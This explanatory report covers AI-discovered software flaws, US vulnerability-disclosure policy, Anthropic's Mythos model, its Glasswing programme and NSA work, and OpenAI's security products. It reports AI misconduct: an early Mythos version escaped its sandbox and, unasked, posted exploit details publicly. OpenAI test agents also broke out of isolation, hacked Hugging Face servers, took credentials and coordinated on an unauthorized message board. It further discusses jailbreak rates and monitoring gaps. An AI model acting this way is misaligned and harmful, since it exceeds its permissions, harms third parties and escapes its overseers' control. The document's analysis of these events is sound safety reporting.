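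The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". On a security mailing list, Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, described independent groups finding the same flaw during the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before publication. In the same discussion, Bagnall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) estimated that about a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

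That one-third figure is one developer's rough estimate, not a yearly rate. If it were a yearly rate, a flaw held for three years would have a 70% chance of being found by others (1 − 0.67^3).

These duplicates may overstate the risk that others will find a spy agency's best flaws, because the bugs that many people find with AI are the ones that AI finds easily. Two experiments tested whether models could rediscover harder flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) took 95 flaws that an AI system had already found in eight software projects and gave the vulnerable code to small, cheap models. The best model found 65 in four attempts. Three inexpensive models, with four attempts each, together found 70 for $66.

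The researchers, who work for a company that sells such tools, had told the models which files to search, which a spy or criminal usually has to work out. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems and network devices, where spy agencies are likely to want flaws. Every model missed the same nine of the 45 flaws in C when given a briefing about the code.

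*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on a harder set of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Even when pointed to the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. So in May 2026, other models could still be unable to find a flaw that the strongest model had found, though stronger models have come out since. An agency could use such tests in its reviews. If a cheap public model can find the router flaw, the board should assume that other people soon will.

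A higher chance of rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy, because attackers are more likely to have the flaw already and the NSA's access is likely to end sooner. But disclosure has become riskier too, because AI also makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch. Bagnall noted this risk and concluded that everyone needs to install fixes at the same time. The board therefore has more reason both to disclose early and to help people install the patch.

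The procedure is also slow by the standards of Linux's developers, who normally allow at most seven calendar days of secrecy once a fix is ready. A disputed flaw can take 13 business days to reach the board, wait for a monthly meeting, and then take seven more business days to be reported to the software's maker.

In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that if companies use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, governments may have few left to exploit. This would reduce the number of disputes over whether to fix or keep a flaw, but an agency with only a handful of working flaws would have more reason to fight to keep each one.

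### EternalBlue

Someone can also steal a flaw that a government keeps secret. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It let an attacker take control of a computer by sending it specially made messages, without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

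On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On May 12, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and spread by itself between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. A researcher slowed it by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

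NotPetya followed on June 27. It entered companies mainly through an update to Ukrainian tax software and spread using EternalBlue, a second leaked NSA exploit, and stolen passwords. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck were among the victims, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

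Microsoft had released the patch before either attack, so the attacks succeeded partly because victims were slow to install it. Patched computers could still be infected by NotPetya through stolen passwords. But if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, far fewer vulnerable computers would have remained by 2017, and the attackers would not have had a polished exploit to copy. The agency would also have lost five years of intelligence, whose value the public cannot judge. The government has not said whether the review board ever considered the flaw.

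Outsiders usually rediscover flaws one by one, but a single theft can expose an agency's whole collection, so the potential damage from theft grows with the number of flaws the agency keeps secret. The charter has members consider how likely an adversary is to discover or acquire a flaw, and "acquire" covers theft. But an agency that underestimates the chance of theft will probably do so for every flaw it submits.

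### Criticisms and replies

The law article *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses WannaCry and NotPetya to show the conflicting interests involved when a government uses software flaws, which many governments consider indispensable for intelligence. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) recounts that Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter for the U.S. review process, defended keeping some flaws, arguing that the government needs them against very capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected. That is a good reason to keep some flaws, but it doesn't show that the process picks the right ones.

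Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. Officials can reasonably worry that publishing the number of kept flaws would show adversaries how large the American arsenal is. Publishing only the percentage kept would reveal less, and an inspector with a security clearance could check the decisions without publishing anything, much as IPCO can in Britain.

The exemption for contracts may do more harm. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The government argues that sellers would refuse to deal without such terms. But the exemption covers some of the flaws most likely to spread, since a seller can often sell the same flaw to someone else.

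Critics also object to the NSA running the secretariat while submitting flaws of its own. In 2016 two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed that the Department of Homeland Security take over the job. The PATCH Act, a bill introduced the next year, would have put that department in charge of the board, but it did not pass. The secretariat's role is only administrative, and the board can outvote the NSA. In the process's early years, the secretariat was also somewhat separate from the NSA's spies because the agency's defensive directorate ran it, but the two sides merged in 2016.

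Moving the secretariat would not remove the NSA's bigger advantage, its knowledge of the flaws. Members from Commerce or the Treasury must judge how likely others are to find a flaw, but the people who know most about it usually work for the agency that wants to keep it secret. NIST had the same difficulty with Dual_EC_DRBG. Independent tests with AI models could give the other members their own evidence.

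Some former intelligence staff think the process already gives away too much. Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argued in 2016 that disclosing a flaw can expose past operations. Once a flaw is public, a foreign government can search its old records for signs that someone used it, and may then find other American tools. This argument is strong for flaws an agency has already used but much weaker for those it has only just found.

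The 2017 charter remains the public statement of American policy. In September 2026, Michael Daniel and the scholar Jason Healey argued in *After the Flood* that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws found by AI. They also recalled that NSA hackers had themselves wanted to disclose some especially dangerous flaws.

The government has started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of software flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the programme's promises were overblown, though it could help organizations decide what to patch first. That would help with flaws once agencies disclose them, but would not settle which ones agencies may keep secret. The charter also binds only government agencies, so it doesn't cover the still-unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported to software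 makers.

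## Anthropic: the Mythos model, Project Glasswing and the NSA

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than any it had built before. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar, an effort it named Project Glasswing. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic engineers were inside the NSA, helping it use the same model against foreign networks. The NSA has different people for spying and defense, and a government board settles some of their disputes, but Anthropic used the same model for both purposes, and mostly its own executives decided who could use it.

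### How Anthropic draws out hacking ability

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests what the company's newest models could do for an attacker. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the usual tests, which ask a model to reproduce known flaws, had become too easy for the model. A high score could also mean that the model had memorized the answers from its training data. The team therefore tested whether it could find zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws and so could not have been memorized.

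For each test, the team puts a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. It starts the model in Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a model read files and run commands, and gives it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model then works without human help. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and either reports a flaw with a demonstration or reports that it found none. Many copies work on different parts of the program, starting with the parts the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reads each report and discards problems that are real but trivial.

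The AI Security Institute's list of elicitation techniques includes most of this. However, the team did not use elaborate prompts, and the user needed little skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

The team looked mainly for memory errors, like the unchecked username in the router example, partly because they are easy to verify. A standard tool watches the program run and flags any misuse of memory, which rules out imaginary bugs. Human contractors then check the most serious findings before Anthropic reports them. By April they had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Because the team focused on memory errors, the April tests reveal less about mistakes that don't crash a program, such as a faulty permission check.

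In one comparison, Anthropic tested whether its models could write working exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another comparison, Anthropic ran its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

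It also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars on average. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a serious flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' computers separate, but could not build a working exploit for it.

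Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. If hacking skill comes from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working alone, other developers will produce it too, even if they try to avoid it by leaving hacking out of the training. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement because the company keeps its training data private, and the statement could be true even if the code that the model learned from included a good deal of security material.

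The tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in April that testers had told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model built an exploit that gave it broad internet access and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites. A model can therefore leak an attack as well as escape. By November, the technology journalist Gangwar (2026) mentioned "going rogue in testing" as a familiar part of the history of Anthropic's strongest models in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

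### What outsiders could check

In April, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Outsiders had to take most of the company's account on trust. In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company's refusal to release details was a big problem. He called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and thought something about the data was fishy.

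Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the text of the report. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and compare the two. A match shows that the company did not change the report after publishing the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that the list of findings is complete. The dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

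Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one that partners received in April.

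Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI found much less clear evidence on how well it discovers them. Serious flaws published by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. The developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than their earlier AI tools. Schneier's doubt about discovery was therefore reasonable, although he lacked the data to call the claim untrue.

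Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its ability to exploit flaws, rather than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the company was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks. They ran it on two new academic benchmarks. ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 patched flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so in the standard setup, though one did in two cases using its own special software.

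ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities, gives each model two hours to exploit each of 898 security flaws. With security defenses switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. In 69 other cases, it got in through a different flaw from the one it was given. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow a full takeover, so Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of those it could have.

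Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. For ExploitBench, it gave the transcripts to the benchmark's designers, who verified the results. A program did the scoring, without human judgment. An outsider could therefore catch false scores but might miss choices about how much effort went into getting the best performance from each model.

The British AI Security Institute ran its own tests on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long series of steps without help. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both networks. On the harder one, according to Epoch AI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try three times has a 1 − 0.7^3 = 66% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute, which has no stake in selling Mythos, confirmed the part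 of Anthropic's claim that matters most for the decision to restrict the model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the partners and offered them up to $100 million in model credits. The offer is generous, but its dollar value depends on Anthropic's own prices, and organizations that build their security work around Mythos may later buy it. Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business are among the partners that have reported results. In June Anthropic extended the programme to roughly 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries.

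According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A bank also used Mythos to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

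Soon after the launch, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mocked the arrangement by comparing Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to sell people a bomb shelter. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and now has a similar programme, but neither fact affects whether his complaint about motive is valid.

Altman's comparison is unfair in one respect, because a bomb creates a new danger, whereas the flaws that Mythos finds were already in the software, in one case for 27 years. If other companies' models catch up within six to 12 months, as Cheng and colleagues expected, someone will find those flaws anyway, and an early start helps the defenders. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales. But the comparison is fair in another respect, because the company that announced the danger also decided who would get protection first. A small software firm or a hospital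 that was not a partner had to wait.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities itself, because much of the internet depends on that software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks each finding from discovery to repair. On November 2 it showed the following.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
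| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to developers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

In all, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and developers had patched about 12% of them. The company calls human review the limiting step. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how severe it is and write a report. People can ask for the raw findings without this review, and many reports now go out that way.

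By late May, the firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. Agreement on severity had been 89% in April, in a much smaller sample. Headline figures for serious flaws therefore depend on who rated the severity.

Once a flaw is reported, the delay comes from the developers, who are often volunteers. They were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. The 5,087 reports average about 7.5 per project, and fixing that many one at a time at that speed would take 15 weeks, longer than the 90 days security researchers normally allow. Companies patch their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning tool that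 Anthropic sells, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

In May Anthropic also gave a milder explanation, that most of the 90-day periods had barely begun. By November this no longer explained much, because the company had sent out 1,129 unreviewed reports by May 22, more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 known patches had fixed flaws from that group, 500 would have had no known patch. Some of those reports may have been mistaken, and some developers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true backlog could be smaller. But the dashboard doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

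Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a figure that makes it look bad. The American government could not give an equivalent figure for its own disclosures.

### Flaws that only the company knows about

The dashboard also gives an idea of how many flaws Anthropic has not disclosed. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and 1,862 of those had been sent to developers, leaving up to 4,147 unreported. Some of these are duplicates of known bugs or too minor to fix. About 28,000 other findings had not been sent to a reviewer or a developer.

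Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the flaws faster, and there is no sign that it is holding them back to use them. For the owner of a vulnerable computer, the result is much the same as if an agency had kept the flaw secret, except that Anthropic intends to report it eventually. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about 240 of the 4,147 flaws within a year, and the experience of Linux's developers suggests that AI has raised the rate. Anyone who stole the list would have all of them.

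Anthropic sets its own rules for handling these flaws. Its policy, like the industry's custom, is to publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. It reports the most severe flaws first and has promised to announce any loosening of its human review in advance. The government's charter doesn't cover these flaws, so no outside board votes on the order in which Anthropic notifies developers, and nobody can appeal. Anthropic describes no role for any government in the process.

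This worked tolerably in 2026 because the company's interests mostly favored disclosure. It had no intelligence staff who wanted the flaws left unpatched, and publishing a patch is good advertising. The NSA arrangement put in doubt whether its interests still favored disclosure.

### Inside the NSA

The Financial Times reported in early June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the engineers were also helping the agency customize the model for specialized applications. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the arrangement, two according to Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026). They expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of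 countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed anything when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) covered the report.

Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that the NSA was reportedly one of the first 40 organizations to get the model under Glasswing. The agency began with defense, testing Mythos on its own systems and then looking for flaws in Microsoft's, and only later explored attack. In June, a government test found flaws in classified US systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that this was an exercise, not an outside break-in. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found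 vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) quotes a widely repeated remark, attributed to the NSA's chief, that the model got into almost all of the classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours".

Better support for the offensive use came in August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article, cites anonymous officials who said that the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the military's defenses with it and looking for weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Two newspapers have now reported that the agency is exploring offensive uses of Mythos. Only the Financial Times has reported the presence of Anthropic's engineers, and nobody has shown that the NSA has used the model in a real operation.

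This happened while the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier. Early in the year they had been negotiating a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic first asked for 25 pages of restrictions. By February it had cut these to bans on domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. In early March the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred it from military work, and the company sued.

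Neither of Anthropic's two conditions concerns hacking foreign networks, so the reported work at the NSA did not break any promise the company made in the dispute. The work is harder to reconcile with Glasswing, which Anthropic had presented as a way to give defenders a head start.

The government's position was also inconsistent. It was Anthropic's customer, its opponent in court and the authority that could shut down its product. In June the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, even some of the engineers who had built them, and two weeks later it lifted the ban without explanation. Anthropic suspended access for everyone in the meantime. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the restrictions also affected the NSA. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by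 September 1, and within a month told them to wait. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting.

WinBuzzer noted that the dispute left open who approves targets and who oversees the model on classified networks. It is just as unclear how flaws would be handled. If the NSA used Mythos to find the flaw in the router's login page with an Anthropic engineer in the room, the agency could argue under the charter for keeping the flaw secret. If it won, the engineer would not be allowed to tell the router's maker, although Anthropic's policy is to tell makers about flaws it finds in its own searches. Secrecy law would almost certainly decide the matter in the agency's favor.

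The NSA might not be able to keep a flaw it finds with Mythos secret for long, though. Anthropic's other staff and any Glasswing partner can point the same model at the same router, and each new organization with access makes it more likely that someone will find and report the flaw. The agency therefore has a reason to want few others to have the model, while Anthropic wants to sell it and to help defenders. Spies and defenders have long argued over equities because they wanted the same flaws, and now they may also disagree about who should get the tool that finds them.

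### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

In late May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model but differ in the systems around it.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flags the request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic lifts the hacking restrictions for Mythos partners in cybersecurity. The company tuned the classifiers to be cautious and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless questions. They flagged requests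 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic can't separate the model's offensive skills from its defensive ones, so it separates the users. That separation depends on its classifiers and its vetting of Mythos customers. In Anthropic's hacking tests, which did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, Fable made no progress with the classifiers on. More than 1,000 hours of outside attempts in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards whatever the request. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them.

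To do this, Anthropic needs to see what users do, so it now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It has promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after that period in almost all cases.

The early record is good but limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable misuse the company disrupted between December and August. One case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The others used weaker models. The company could only include misuse it had noticed, and Fable had been public for less than three months of that period.

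Anthropic has kept the arrangement through two updates. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, from September, describes the same two forms. For version 5.2, released on November 9, organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic first offered Mythos to some 50 chosen partners, and it is now becoming an ordinary product. The change is fairer to small defenders, but each new customer is another organization whose staff could misuse the model or lose control of their access.

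### Walls inside the company

Anthropic has published its measurements of the danger alongside its remedies. In April the Frontier Red Team published its assessment on the day the company launched Glasswing. In May several of the same researchers published the results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym in a post that also mentioned the company's verification programme for security customers. The British tests support Anthropic's measurements, but its announcements about Mythos and Glasswing describe no rule separating the people who measure the danger from those who sell the remedy.

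They describe no such barrier for the NSA work either. The law on classified information probably prevents the engineers from bringing back some of what they learn there, which protects the agency's secrets from Anthropic's other customers. A barrier protecting those customers' secrets from the agency would matter at least as much, because a partner's exchanges with Mythos can reveal the weak points in the partner's software. Anthropic's rule that it uses stored traffic only for safety purposes comes closest to such a barrier.

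The 30-day retention rule is hard to apply to a customer like the NSA. Keeping the agency's traffic would give Anthropic a record of American intelligence targets, but without it the company could not watch for misuse by the customer most able to do damage with the model. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcements whether it keeps the NSA's traffic.

There is no evidence that any partner's data has reached the NSA. But a European bank that lets Mythos read its software now has the same reason to hesitate as a company that shows its code to the NSA's defenders. The bank has only Anthropic's word about how Anthropic handles what the model reads.

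## OpenAI: cyber products, hacking tests and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also measures its models' hacking ability as a danger and sells it as a product. In July 2026, models whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Four weeks later, OpenAI offered security professionals a hacking model that refused far fewer requests than its predecessor.

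### Who gets the permissive models

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access in February 2026, as described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Its newest coding model could work alone for hours or days, which helped attackers as well as defenders. The company therefore strengthened safeguards for all users and gave vetted defenders easier access. OpenAI now uses Trusted Access to decide who can use Daybreak, its range of security products.

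OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and, like Anthropic, screens requests with classifiers. In August OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the screening from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so that defenders can look for flaws, study malicious software, respond to break-ins and check patches. Daybreak Red offers models with extra training in security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to build exploits and refuse fewer requests.

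OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening barely changes the result because the model still refuses, so the important boundary for this kind of work is between Blue and Red. An engineer at the router company could use Blue to find the unchecked username and test the patch, but would probably need Red to write a program that takes over the router.

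Both tiers require proof of identity, secure accounts and a legal statement about the customer's work, and OpenAI monitors use. Since September 1, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. Companies apply through their administrator, and governments use a separate form. Customers may test only systems they own or run, or that the owner has explicitly allowed them to test. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, and teams that develop exploits or imitate attackers can ask for Red.

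These checks are better at establishing who a customer is than what the customer will do. A penetration tester with a real employer could still use the model to attack someone else's router. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI is also selling the models widely. IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are among the partners that can build them into their own products, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber and Expands Its Daybreak Security Program* (2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion to its Daybreak security program, and local governments, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software can register for access and training, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. This partly addresses the objection to Project Glasswing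 that small defenders had to wait.

### Danger ratings and the delay of Astra

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities as High or Critical under its *Preparedness Framework* policy. It won't release a model rated High until it considers the model's safeguards sufficient. A model rated Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

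OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. It can delay a launch, as Peters reported in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases* when the company made the committee independent in 2024. Its members then included Paul Nakasone, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command.

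On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Three days later it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had rated High.

The two decisions are consistent, since they concern different models. But the August 10 announcement contains both the rating and the offer, and OpenAI, which did the rating, stood to gain from a result below Critical. OpenAI wrote that the model had improved on some tasks, though not enough to reach Critical. It did not say how much more improvement would have been enough.

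The delay is better evidence that the ratings can restrain OpenAI, because the company held back its most advanced model. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had rated that high. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that Anthropic also used. OpenAI worried that the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it collected 20 newer ones. Astra did far better on those than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had known about.

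OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra anyway, but gave the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue. When the company tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 got past Astra itself, so OpenAI has to rely on classifiers and account monitoring to catch those.

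### A hacking test that reached another company

The break-in happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of 898 flaws that Anthropic had also used on its models. In each task, an AI agent must exploit a program on a test computer and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release.

OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the classifiers to estimate the most the models could do. This is ordinary capability elicitation, and the reasoning is sound, because GPT-5.6 Sol completes almost none of the advanced hacking requests with its refusals in place. A test with the safeguards on would mostly have measured how often it refuses.

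The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. From July 8, they got around both limits through a shared software service. OpenAI later established in a technical report that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed a problem on July 19, when agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced this publicly on July 21. It said that none of its own customer data was affected.

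The argument for testing with weakened safeguards doesn't justify leaving off monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and alert a person, because these would not have lowered the score as a filter that blocks hacking requests would have. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, as it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved the monitors after studying the incident.

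OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT can make them over 100 times less likely to attack nearby systems during ExploitGym. Testers who add all of these protections might also change the ability they are trying to measure, but they could still keep a version of the instructions that forbids attacks on anything but the assigned target.

OpenAI can learn that a model is Critical only by testing it, so the stricter rules for Critical models begin after some of the riskiest tests have taken place. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, so the research model never received that rating. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign of Critical ability. The break-in resembles the framework's second condition, a new attack from a general goal. But hundreds of agents pooled their work, and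 they got in partly with credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, so the attack is weaker evidence of what one agent could do against a well-defended target.

### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

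OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part, but the size of the run made a board more likely. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up such a board when it got stuck, a run of 10,000 agents would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of producing at least one, and a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Testers make many attempts to see a model's best performance, but this also makes rare misconduct more likely to appear. In this case, one agent started the main board and others found it within hours.

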